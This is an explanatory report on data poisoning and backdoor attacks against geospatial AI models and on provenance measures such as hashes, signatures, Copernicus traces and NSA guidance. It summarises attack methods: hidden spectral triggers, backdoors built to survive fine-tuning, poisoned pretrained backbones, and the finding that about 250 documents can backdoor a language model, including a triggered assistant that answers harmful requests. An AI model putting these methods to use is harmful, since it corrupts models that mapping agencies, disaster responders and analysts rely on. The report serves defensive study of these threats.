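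Guo and colleagues used everyday photographs, and their method may not transfer easily to satellite images. An aerial scene often has no single dominant object, so it is less clear which part the attacker should redraw. However, collections such as RS5M are used to train the same general kind of model, and few people have read their captions. A poisoned image with an accurate caption would also pass a check that compares the two, so the filter used to remove mismatched pairs from SkyScript would be little help.

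### Boxes in the wrong place and missing objects

Many GeoAI systems detect objects, drawing a box around each ship or aircraft and naming it. This gives an attacker more to interfere with than a model that only classifies image tiles. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe their backdoor as the first designed specifically for object detectors in satellite and aerial images. They poison training examples by moving boxes off their objects, changing the objects' classes, or both. When the trigger is present, the trained detector can then put a box in the wrong place or give the object the wrong name.

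Moving the boxes resembles the shifted building outlines in Las Vegas, except that the error appears only with the trigger. Moving them also helps the attack work on very small objects, because a box drawn tightly around a car contains only a few pixels, and moving it brings in more background from which the model can learn. Huang and colleagues tested the method on two public collections, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, and report better results than earlier attacks. If a detector misplaced a ship by 50 metres, the ship count would still be right, so a user who checked only the count would miss the error.

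Segmentation attacks have also become more precise. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, which used street scenes for self-driving cars, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which wrong label the model would give, such as "road" for cars. Dräger and colleagues did not. The attacks succeeded 91% to 98% of the time across three networks and four types of attack, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of clean models. Zhang, Tian and colleagues could also limit the backdoor to the one car that carried the trigger, or to red cars. In an overhead image, the equivalent would be a model that maps every launcher at a base except the marked ones.

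Two details suggest that this attack would be harder in overhead imagery. The best trigger was usually about an eighth as wide as the object it hid. A car is around 15 pixels long in the sharpest commercial satellite images, so its trigger would be only about two pixels wide, which leaves little room for a pattern. A 60-metre hangar would allow a trigger 25 pixels wide. The attack also worked poorly on rare objects. It erased 94% of car pixels but only 1% of train pixels, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of trains in the dataset. The objects that a military attacker would most like to hide are often rare in training data too.

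### Light outside the visible range

EuroSAT is a collection of images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each image has 13 bands, which cover different ranges of wavelengths. Islam and colleagues used EuroSAT to test whether an attacker could hide a trigger in only some of the bands.

In one experiment, researchers added a bright square to 10% of the training images in each class and changed the labels to "river". In one version, the square appeared in all 13 bands. For the others, they measured which bands a clean model relied on most to recognise rivers, then put the square only in those bands or only in the rest. Eight existing defences performed poorly against the all-band version, and none stopped the attack when the trigger was in selected bands. The researchers assumed the attacker was a contractor who trains the model and hands it over. Such an attacker can also adjust the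 training itself, and so has more control than someone who only supplies data.

Reviewers usually check such images as ordinary colour pictures, which use only three of the bands. The bands that mattered most for rivers included red, green and blue, so a reviewer would see a square in those but not one in the less important bands. Checking all 13 bands separately would reveal the hidden square, but few people do that for thousands of images.

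This kind of trigger would be very difficult to reproduce on the ground, because real materials reflect light over a wide range of wavelengths and the attacker would need one that was bright in certain bands and inconspicuous in the others. No material would work in the cirrus band, one of the bands the model relied on. Water vapour absorbs nearly all the light in that band before it can reach the ground and return, so the band records high cloud but very little of the surface.

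The experiments above used optical or infrared images, and their results may not apply to radar. Dräger and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to radar images misled models that had already been trained. But a faint blended trigger might be lost in the grain of a radar image, and a physical trigger would have to change the echo through its shape or material instead of its colour.

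### How much poison an attacker could place

The experiments on overhead images used poisoning rates between 1% and 30%. Dräger and colleagues chose 30% because higher rates made the trigger more effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary images. At the weakest blend they tried, accuracy on ordinary UC Merced images was around 92% with 10% of the data poisoned and 63% with 40%.

A poisoning rate of 30% is plausible only where a single supplier provides a large part of the data. In a training set of 100,000 tiles, an attacker would have to alter and relabel 30,000 of them, and even a quick review of random samples would include many poisoned tiles. The 10% rate used by Islam and colleagues is also high for an outsider, but the contractor they had in mind could easily reach it.

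The 2% to 5% that Guo and colleagues needed is a lot for a large web collection. In RS5M, which has five million images, 2% would be 100,000. Carlini and colleagues' highest estimate of the share of a web dataset that an attacker could cheaply control through lapsed domains is 0.79%, less than half the lowest poisoning rate for which Guo and colleagues give a success rate.

Small datasets used in the final stage of training are much easier to poison. Poisoning 5% of RSICap would mean tampering with about 130 images, roughly a quarter of one expert's share of the captioning.

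The poisoning rate is also an unreliable way to compare attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent pattern in attack success. A result from 1,050 aerial images therefore can't be scaled up to a national mapping programme by applying the same percentage.

### Triggers in the file and triggers on the ground

An attacker using a digital trigger must be able to alter both the training data and the images that the finished model later receives. Someone who can edit those incoming images could paint out a launcher without a backdoor. With a backdoor, however, the edit can be slight and the launcher stays in the picture, so an analyst who compares the image with another source finds nothing missing. This may be useful to an insider or to someone who can forge a satellite's downlink, but few attackers have such access.

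A physical trigger avoids the problem because the satellite captures it in the image the model receives. Good evidence from outside GeoAI shows that such triggers can work. Abbasi and colleagues describe studies in which sunglasses, stickers and printed T-shirts were effective triggers under many conditions, but were sensitive to placement, camera angle and image quality.

None of the experiments on overhead imagery described here put a trigger on the ground and photographed it from above. That would be harder than editing a file, partly because the attacker doesn't decide how the user will cut an image into tiles, so a marking could land anywhere in a tile or be split between two. Shadows, dust and snow would also change the marking's appearance. The marking would have to be large, too. In free images with 10-metre pixels, a white square 25 pixels wide would be 250 metres across.

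An attacker who works only with physical objects would also have trouble poisoning the training data. They could paint roofs or fields and wait for satellites to photograph them, but annotators would then label most of the images correctly. Lanier and colleagues simulated roughly this attack, and it hardly worked. An attacker who also bribed a labeller could combine real markings with false labels, which could train the model to associate the two. Among these studies, Brewer and colleagues came closest to testing that combination, using a white square that was always in the corner of the image.

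## Poisoned pretrained models and machine-made labels

A contractor could check every tile in its own training set and still deliver a poisoned model, because part of what the model learns comes from other people's pretrained weights, embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise each place) or model-generated labels. The contractor seldom has the data behind any of them.

### How a backdoor survives fine-tuning

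Suppose an attacker publishes an encoder, the part of a pretrained model that turns a tile into an internal description. The attacker has trained it to give any tile with a certain trigger almost the same description as a tile showing a car park. A contractor downloads the encoder, adds a new final layer and trains that layer on clean tiles. The layer learns to label this description "car park". This completes the backdoor, because the model will now give the same label to any tile with the trigger.

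If the contractor leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, the backdoor stays intact. If it retrains the whole model, the backdoor may fade, but only as a side effect. No clean tile contains the trigger, so none corrects the model's response to it. In a simple layer, each training step changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × a × e

where a is the strength of the signal passing through the weight, e is the error at the output and η sets the size of the step. If a signal responds only to the trigger, a is zero on every clean tile and the weight doesn't change. Most weights in a real model carry ordinary signals as well, so fine-tuning does disturb them, but unevenly. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, describes an attack that plants the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning barely alters.

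Older attacks often failed when the victim retrained the whole model. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite one attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0%. In their own method, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the model to imitate what victims might do, and designs a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the encoder on the trigger and the victim's likely task together. Finally, the attacker trains the model to suppress its response to the trigger, but the response returns once someone fine-tunes the model.

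They tested this on aerial scenes with ResNet-50, a common network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacker used images from the RESISC collection, the victim fine-tuned the model on UC Merced, and the trigger was meant to make the model label every scene "parking lot". It succeeded on 87.46% of the images that showed something else, excluding those the model had already mistaken for parking lots. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 89.00%, about the same as with the other attacks they tried. The attack succeeded less often on two newer encoders, CLIP (48.91%) and DINOv2 (39.74%).

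The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly closely. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using photographs of house numbers, and after fine-tuning it changed the model's output for 45.22% of such pictures. When the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same. They also added the trigger digitally to the image file.

### BadBone

Some users adapt the downloaded model through visual prompt learning. They freeze the model, called the backbone, and train only a small addition to the image, such as a border of coloured pixels, that steers the backbone towards a new task. Some versions insert the addition inside the model instead. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models*, list prompt learning among the main ways to adapt such models.

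*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor aimed at these users. The attacker alternates between training a border as a victim would and adjusting the backbone so that the border and the trigger together produce a wrong answer. The backdoor still works when the victim later trains a different border on clean data. Without a border, the trigger had no more effect than on a clean model, so testing the downloaded model before adapting it would not have revealed the backdoor.

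One of the tests used EuroSAT satellite images, with a small white square as the trigger. A backdoored ResNet-50 labelled 96.92% of the triggered images "annual crop", compared with 10.68% for a clean one, about the share expected with ten classes. The backdoored model was also more accurate on ordinary images (95.48% against 75.68%), so a contractor choosing by accuracy would have picked it. It was more accurate because the attacker had trained it on 5,000 clean images from the same collection.

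The researchers tested six existing defences on everyday photographs, not on EuroSAT, and found them largely ineffective. Two of the three detection tools classified all six poisoned models as clean, and the third reliably caught only the models built on one of the three networks. Of the three methods for removing a backdoor, one left the attack mostly working and another ruined the model's accuracy without stopping the attack.

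The remaining method, CLP, did remove the backdoor. Yang, Wen and colleagues still count it as a failure because accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. That seems harsh, since a clean copy of the same network reached only 54.10%. The attacker's own training had added most of the accuracy that the user lost.

The attack also depends on the victim following the attacker's advice for matching the backbone's original classes to the new ones. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

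### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a geospatial foundation model such as Prithvi (from IBM and NASA), Clay or TerraMind. The backbones in these two studies were pretrained on general images, and the researchers used overhead images only to plant the backdoor or adapt the model. Geospatial models often take many spectral bands and images from several dates as input, and their users often want a label for every pixel. These differences could make a backdoor easier or harder to preserve.

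Guessing the user's task would probably be a smaller obstacle for the attacker, because many users adapt these models to the same few jobs, such as mapping land cover, crops or disaster damage. The attacker would also need people to download the poisoned version. An unfamiliar account offering a copy of Prithvi already adapted to flood mapping is a more plausible source of a poisoned model than IBM or NASA.

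### How much poison pretraining needs

An attacker who can't publish a model might try to get poisoned examples into the training data of a laboratory that does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of poisoning in language models depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so the large size of pretraining datasets may offer little protection.

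The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

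They measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

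The likely reason, as in clean fine-tuning, is that ordinary examples lack the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

General damage follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoning rate rose. The results roughly fitted

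Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would normally be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples with a very large influence. Either way, adding clean data should dilute an attack that aims to make a model worse everywhere, whereas it may do little against a backdoor.

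No one appears to have directly replicated the 250-document result. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, a question Souly and colleagues left open. In one test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the attacker's output in 3.1% of triggered samples after pretraining and 1.3% after the last stage, both with wide margins of error. Clean models never gave that output. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, hundreds of times higher than in the 13-billion-parameter models, so the test provides little evidence about whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

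The 250-document result matters for GeoAI because the experiments on overhead images used poisoning rates of 1% to 30%. In RS5M, 1% would be 50,000 images, while 250 images would be 0.005%. If a fixed number of poisoned images were enough for satellite models too, an attacker could succeed with a much smaller share of the data than those experiments tested.

There are several reasons to doubt that the number carries over:

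- The trigger phrase was identical every time. A marking on a roof looks different in each image.
- Each poisoned document gave the model hundreds of random fragments to predict after the trigger, and each prediction was a small lesson. A tile in a classification dataset has only one label. A tile with a label for every pixel may be closer to the text case.
- Many geospatial models learn by reconstructing images, so there is no label to falsify during pretraining.

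The image experiments described earlier don't settle the question. A direct test would add many more clean tiles while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

### Instructions for geospatial assistants

The text results apply more directly to assistants that answer questions about maps and images, because these are usually built on language models. Developers fine-tune these models on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. Rao and colleagues warned that poisoned instructions could, for example, make such a model work out and reveal where people live.

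Souly and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on a general assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their poisoned examples gave helpful answers to harmful requests that contained a trigger, while other examples refused harmful requests without it. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. The assistant still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was absent. A poisoned geospatial assistant might describe harbours correctly but report that they are empty whenever a question contains a certain phrase, though nobody appears to have tested this.

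Poisoned text in a language model's training data can also affect an assistant built on that model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. It argues that earlier work concentrated on small sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. That objection is fair for general propaganda, but even a source that small could be enough for a backdoor that needs a few hundred documents.

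### Published embeddings

Some users work with a model's published outputs and never download the model itself. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations gives every 10-metre square of land a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, for each year from 2017 to 2024. Places with similar surfaces and seasons get similar embeddings, so a user can label a few hundred places, train a simple classifier on their embeddings and map a whole country. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) reports about 24% less error on average than the next-best method in each test.

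The training data included more than three billion images and other gridded measurements, mostly from space agencies and public research bodies. They included optical and radar images, laser measurements of tree height, and data on elevation, climate and gravity. Two text sources were at least partly crowdsourced. The team took articles with coordinates from an April 2024 copy of English Wikipedia, and also used GBIF, a database of plant, animal and fungus sightings that includes volunteers' records.

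The team filtered both, for example by removing very short Wikipedia articles and sightings with doubtful coordinates, but neither of these filters would catch a well-written false article about a real place. Wikipedia's periodic copies are also the kind of source that frontrunning poisoning exploits.

The text probably had little influence. In the training objective, matching the text had a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for reconstructing the measurements, though these weights are only a rough guide because the terms they multiply can differ in size. The text also affected where the model trained. About 1.2 million of the 5.1 million candidate sites were chosen because they had an article or a sighting. A false entry could therefore have added a site, but its satellite images would still have been genuine.

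Google has published the embeddings, the list of sources, the coordinates of the training sites and the test data, so users can inspect all of these. They can also make a map and compare it with their own field visits. But the published material listed in the paper doesn't include the model's weights, so users can't run the model on an image with a suspected trigger. They also can't trace an odd embedding back to a particular image or article, and a reviewer can't check the 64 numbers one by one because they have no individual meaning.

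This makes direct tampering hard to see. Someone who controlled a copy of the files could replace the numbers for a port with those of an empty shore. Each replacement would be a valid embedding, and users would have no picture in which to notice a mismatch. Comparing the copy with Google's original would expose the change, but not an error already in the original.

A backdoor would be harder to exploit through annual embeddings, because the attacker's trigger would have to be on the ground when the satellites passed. A marking that lasted a week would probably have little effect on a summary of the whole year.

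Embeddings also give each label more influence, because users need so few labels. Brown and colleagues ran some tests with ten labels per class and others with only one. One of their methods gives each place the label of the most similar labelled example, so one false label could spread to every place that most resembles the mislabelled example.

### Labels from another model

Developers increasingly use one model to label the training data for the next. Google and Microsoft, for example, publish building outlines that models have drawn from satellite images across much of the world. Anyone who trains a new model on these outlines also trains it on the earlier model's mistakes.

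A labelling model's mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of object, which makes them more harmful than the same number of scattered mistakes. If the labelling model overlooks nearly all thatched roofs, for example, a new model trained on its labels learns to classify thatch as bare ground. An attacker who poisons the labelling model can therefore corrupt the new model without editing any labels in the new dataset.

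A labelling model with a backdoor could also help an attacker who alters real objects. Painted roofs do little to poison a dataset when annotators label them correctly, as in the attack that Lanier and colleagues simulated. But a labelling model that has learned to ignore buildings with that marking will label every painted roof "bare ground". The new dataset then contains both the trigger and the false label, and a model trained on it can acquire the backdoor without sharing any weights with the labelling model. If no marked roofs appear in the images, the labels look normal and the backdoor isn't passed on. This follows from how backdoors work, but no one appears to have tested it on overhead images.

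Machine-made labels can be used to train further models, as they were for AlphaEarth. One of its training targets was the National Land Cover Database, a map of the United States made from satellite images and carefully selected labels using an older type of machine learning. Brown and colleagues included it to see whether existing maps would help, and gave it half the weight of most other sources. It generally improved their results.

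The land-cover map covers only the United States, but the model uses the same weights everywhere. An error in the map could therefore have slightly changed the embeddings of a farm in Brazil and any crop map made from them. If the mapmakers later corrected the error, the published embeddings would stay the same until Google retrained the model and released new ones.

Machine-made labels can also end up in test data. Brown and colleagues rejected many existing geospatial benchmarks, partly because the labels came from maps made by other models. A model that repeats the labelling errors scores well on such a benchmark, as in the port example.

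## Provenance records and what they can prove

Someone who downloads images, labels or pretrained weights usually learns little about how they were made. Provenance records fill part of that gap by listing where the data came from, who handled them, and what each person or program did to them. Cryptography can make these records very hard to forge, but an authentic record can describe false data. If a bribed annotator labels an aircraft hangar "barn" and signs the label, the signature shows who chose the label but not that it is wrong.

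### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel in a satellite image alters its hash just as thoroughly. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so a download whose hash matches the publisher's is almost certainly the publisher's file.

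A hash doesn't show who computed it. An attacker who can replace an image on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file would need the private key to sign it again. Users still have to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, which they usually learn from a certificate issued by an organisation they trust.

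### From the satellite to the archive

Suppose the disaster agency's contractor wants to cut a training tile from an image that the European satellite Sentinel-2A captured on 20 April 2023. *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (Crosby and Brenning, 2022) traces the usual path of an image before it reaches an archive, from the lens and detector through the onboard computer, the radio link and the ground station to the processing software. The paper reports that data from each stage is simply trusted at the next, with error-correcting codes that catch accidental damage but not tampering.

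Crosby and Brenning, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposed a sealed device that reads each raw frame directly from the detector and signs it immediately. The signature would also cover the time, position and orientation, measured by the device's own instruments. Each image's description would include the hash of the previous image, so a missing image would break the chain of hashes. An independent body would build and inspect the device, because the satellite's operator might be dishonest. At the time, they were preparing a prototype for the International Space Station.

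The public record of the Sentinel-2A image starts later, on the ground. ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service Interface Control Document* (2024), which uses this image as an example, specifies a central register for the European Union's Earth-observation programme. The register stores a signed entry, called a trace, when someone creates, copies or deletes an image product or declares it obsolete. Each trace gives the product's name, size and hash. It can also include hashes of the product's files and of the earlier products used to make it.

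A user can therefore trace the image from level 2, where software has corrected for atmospheric effects, through level 1 to the raw data at level 0. If a producer finds that a calibration file was faulty, it can use the same links to look up every product that depended on that file.

To check a download, the contractor computes its hash with the BLAKE3 function and compares it with the hash in the register, which can be read without an account. The official software, *trace cli*, can also check the signatures. Only authorised users can add traces, and Copernicus supplies their certificates.

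According to the specification, the signature covers the product's details but not the type of event or the time of registration. Someone who wants to know when a producer withdrew an image therefore has to trust the register as well as the signer. ESA recommends the traces for products from Sentinel-1, 2, 3, 5P and 6, and the register can accept data from other sources. The register doesn't track what users do with an image, so the contractor has to keep its own records of that.

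### From the archive to the training set

The contractor would probably find the image through a SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog (STAC), a standard format for listing files by place and time. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), an international standards body, publishes the specification, which covers data such as satellite scenes, maps and machine-learning labels. According to OGC, many working systems use STAC. One is a library of 1.4 million licensed images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025), where users can train models on images from commercial suppliers such as Planet and Capella.

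The documentation of PySTAC, a software library for working with STAC catalogues, lists the checksum as an optional field, so wide use of STAC doesn't mean wide use of hashes. If the publisher includes a checksum, the entry uses the multihash format, which includes a code for the hash function.

TorchGeo, a free software library that loads many research datasets, can compare downloaded files with checksums stored in its own code. An attacker who alters a dataset on its host doesn't automatically control the library too, so the check can catch the change. But users have traditionally had to switch the check on, and it has relied on MD5, an old hash function. Someone who prepares both files can give a clean file and a poisoned one the same MD5 hash, though matching the hash of someone else's existing file is much harder.

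Publishers should also version their catalogues, keeping the old entry when they issue a new one, so that a builder can record exactly which release it used. STAC has an optional extension for versioning.

OGC (2026) publishes a more specialised standard for labels, the Training Data Markup Language. It has fields for who labelled the examples, what procedure they followed, how they prepared the images and how good the labels are. It can also list every example added, changed or deleted between two versions of a dataset. A reviewer with this list might notice that all 200 changes in an update concern the same port.

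The standard lets software developers leave out some of these fields, and OGC states that it did not consider security when writing the standard. Unless the publisher also signs the record, a false name in the labeller field looks just like a true one. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists an international version, ISO 19178-1, published in May 2025, and a revision that reached the final approval stage in September 2026. Formal approval doesn't show how many dataset makers use the standard.

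OGC also lets builders attach a fuller history in the format of ISO 19115, the main international standard for describing geographic data. The standard's lineage model lists a dataset's sources and each processing step, and can include dates and the people responsible. The European Union's INSPIRE rules for public map data required a lineage statement, but a few sentences of free text were enough to comply. Such a statement might give the source as "aerial photographs and local records" without identifying any files.

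The contractor can combine these records in a training manifest, a list of everything that goes into a training run. For each tile, the manifest lists the hashes of the image and its label, the archived image the tile came from, the labeller or map edit that produced the label, and the processing steps. It also identifies the pretrained weights, the software and the tiles held back for testing. At 32 bytes per hash, the image and label hashes for 100,000 tiles would need only 6.4 megabytes.

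The contractor then signs the manifest. If anyone later changes a label, its hash will no longer match the manifest, and if they change the manifest to fit, the signature will no longer be valid. The training program can check both before each run.

A hash gives less assurance about pretrained weights. If IBM or NASA publishes a hash for the Prithvi model, the contractor can confirm that its copy is unaltered, but not that the original is free of backdoors. A copy that someone has legitimately adapted for flood mapping will also fail the check, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

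### Why a cropped tile no longer matches

The hashes in the Copernicus register are for the files the archive published, but models rarely train on those files as they are. Sentinel-2's sharpest bands are 10,980 pixels wide, and the contractor might cut them into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. Each tile is a new file with its own hash, and comparing that hash with the larger image's doesn't show whether the tile came from that image. Copernicus records separate hashes for individual bands, so a user can check one band without the others, but it records none for smaller pieces.

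Re-encoding an image can change its hash even if every pixel stays the same. TIFF, a common format for satellite images, lets programs arrange the same picture in different ways, each with a different hash. A builder can avoid this by always hashing the pixel values in a fixed order. That doesn't help with lossy compression, which alters pixels to save space, or with reprojection, which fits an image to a different map grid. If a new pixel falls halfway between two old ones with values of 100 and 104, the software may give it their average, 102. Nobody can recover the original values from 102 alone, because 101 and 103 have the same average.

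Perceptual hashes are designed to stay the same after small changes. *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations* (2022), another paper from Sandia, rejects them because they allow too many kinds of change. This tolerance is a serious weakness against poisoning, since attacks such as Dräger and colleagues' blended trigger rely on changes that a reviewer might overlook.

The Sandia researchers proposed reversing the processing instead. Their example is a basic correction for differences between a sensor's detectors:

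corrected value = raw value × gain + offset

If raw pixel values of 1, 2 and 3 are multiplied by a gain of 10 and then increased by offsets of 5, 1 and 7, the corrected values are 15, 21 and 37. A user who knows the gain and offsets can reverse the arithmetic and check the result against the satellite's original signature without receiving the raw image. In a demonstration, the researchers treated a sample image from Planet as raw data and applied simulated corrections. The corrected image failed the signature check, but the restored image passed.

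The user also needs to check the gain and offsets. A dishonest processor could change the first pixel from 15 to 95 and report its offset as 85 instead of 5. Reversing the correction would still give 1, so the signature would match. The researchers propose that the satellite operator sign one set of correction values and use it for many images, which would prevent a processor from inventing offsets to suit a particular scene.

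This method works only for reversible steps, so it can't handle lossy compression or orthorectification (the removal of distortions caused by terrain and camera angle). Most training images have been through at least one of these.

### Signed processing records

Operators usually document irreversible steps with signed records. When a program crops an image, it records the hash of the image it read, the position of the crop, its own version number and the hash of the tile it wrote, and the operator signs this record. If another program then reprojects the tile, its record starts with the last hash in the previous record, so a user can trace the training tile back to the archive.

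The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed a similar system for photographs, video and other media. Its *Content Credentials* specification describes signed packages of statements about a file's history, which users decide whether to trust based on who signed them. An editor who changes the file adds the change to the history and signs it again. The encyclopaedia article *Content Credentials* dates the current version to January 2026 and lists Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the BBC among the coalition's members.

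Most of these are media and technology companies, so their support is little evidence of adoption by satellite archives. C2PA (2025) also describes the system as opt-in. A genuine image may therefore have no credentials, and a builder who rejected every image without them would lose a lot of good data.

A signed record shows who vouches for a processing step, but the signer could still be lying. A dishonest contractor could crop a tile, add a faint trigger and record only the crop, and the input and output hashes would both be correct. The Sandia researchers raise the same objection to C2PA's approach and point out that the problem is worse when a supplier withholds the original image.

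If the original image is public, as Sentinel-2 images are, an auditor can detect a trigger added during processing by repeating the contractor's steps. The auditor downloads the archived image, checks it against the Copernicus register, runs the recorded steps with the same software and compares the resulting tile with the contractor's. An added trigger would show up as a difference. Auditors could do this for a random sample of tiles, though a small sample might miss poisoned tiles if they are rare.

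Another option is to let only inspected software sign its output. OGC's *Testbed-20* describes a trial of this by the company Secure Dimensions. The program accepts an image only if it has a valid certificate, then issues a certificate for the result and logs the run in a permanent catalogue. Users must trust whoever inspected the software and whoever runs it, but no longer each person who processes an image.

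In the same trials, another company, Spacebel, issued signed credentials for satellite products and included the hash of each linked file in its link. It also outlined how a single credential could cover a finished product and all the intermediate ones, much as the Copernicus traces do. The two companies' systems worked together in tests, but they were prototypes. A demonstration program stood in for the space agencies, and Spacebel skipped the steps that establish who may issue credentials.

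### What a valid record certifies

The table applies these records to four kinds of corruption described earlier. It assumes that everyone has kept the records properly and that nobody has stolen a key.

| Case | Does the hash match? | What the record proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a picture behind a link | No, if the publisher hashed the original | The download differs from what the publisher saw | Whether the original was sound |
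| Someone vandalises a map just before a snapshot | Yes | The builder has the published snapshot | Whether the edits in it are true |
| A ground station accepts a spoofed signal | Yes, if the first hash dates from after reception | The data haven't changed since they arrived | Whether the satellite sent them |
| A labeller enters false labels | Yes | Who signed the labels, and that they haven't changed | Whether the labels fit the images |

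The hash reveals the swapped picture because the attacker swaps it after the publisher has computed the hash. In the other cases, the false data are already there when someone computes the first hash, so they pass later checks, as true data would, unless someone alters them.

A hash check misses a swapped picture if the publisher computes the hash after the swap. Domains can change hands before a collection comes out, so the publisher needs to hash each picture when first examining it, not on the day of release. The check also flags harmless pictures, because most changes are probably innocent. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a builder who discarded every mismatch in 2023 would have lost about 62% of the pictures still online.

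For a vandalised map snapshot, more detailed lineage would help more than a stronger hash. OpenStreetMap gives every object a number and every edit a version, account name and time. If the training manifest includes these, rather than only the name of the weekly file, the builder can find out later whether volunteers reversed an edit and remove the tiles it affected. In the Mapbox incident, better records alone might not have prevented the error, because a reviewer approved the false name after the company had flagged it.

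A signature made on the satellite would expose a spoofed downlink, because the attacker wouldn't have the satellite's private key. Some satellites, such as Terra and Aqua, don't sign their data, so a model builder would do better to compare it with another station's copy. A hash can show that a ship-tracking file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not whether the ships in it are real.

Signing an image at capture doesn't help with decoys. Crosby and Brenning say an image's time, location, orientation, origin, content and view must all be trustworthy. By "view" they mean that nobody has staged the scene or blocked the sensor, and they acknowledge that a staged scene can defeat every other control. They consider hiding an object from a satellite impractical in most cases, because an adversary rarely knows exactly when a satellite will take a picture. But an adversary who leaves a dummy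 aircraft on a runway for two years doesn't need to know the timing.

Signed labels are most useful after someone has discovered a dishonest labeller. If the five experts behind RSICap shared its 2,585 images equally and signed their captions, the publisher could find and recheck the roughly 517 images that any one of them captioned. Without signatures, it would have to recheck all 2,585. The threat of being identified might also deter some dishonest labellers, though not someone using a stolen account.

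Crosby and Brenning compare their signing device to a notary, who can confirm who signed a statement and when, but not whether it is true. A signature on a dataset has the same limit. To check whether the data is accurate, someone has to compare it with evidence from another source, such as another satellite's image, a second annotator's label or a visit to the site.

### Official guidance

The US government recommends many of these measures in *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance from the National Security Agency, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA released the first version on 22 May 2025.

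The guidance advises organisations to keep a signed provenance database that lets them add entries but not quietly change old ones. The data's creators should sign the original, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. An organisation that permanently crops, resizes or flips an image should store the result as a new entry with a description of the change. Before each training run, it should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop and audit the whole database.

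The guidance recommends that publishers of link lists provide hashes and that users discard any file that doesn't match its hash. For sources such as Wikipedia, it suggests copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for review. The agencies admit that this still depends on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

The agencies' advice on certification is weaker. They want suppliers of datasets and foundation models to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign such a certificate if it never looked for poison, or if it looked and missed it. The certificate is more useful if the supplier also describes how it filtered the data and provides test results, which the agencies call ideal.

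Web-crawled data has no original version to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make poisoning harder, but it fails if the websites share a source. The apps that showed a false label for New York, for example, all got it from Mapbox. The method also suits satellite tiles poorly, because a dataset builder's crop of a scene may appear nowhere else.

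The guidance quotes a definition of content credentials under which these provenance records provide context for judging a file but can't establish on their own whether its content is true.

NGA buys and uses large numbers of GeoAI models, so its requirements could influence the whole industry. In September 2024 it launched a pilot scheme to accredit models for geospatial intelligence (NGA, 2024). The scheme evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models and how robust those procedures are. NGA also set up a responsible AI training course that ends with developers and users signing a pledge. NGA did not mention the origin of training data in its announcement, though a review of how a model was developed could include it.

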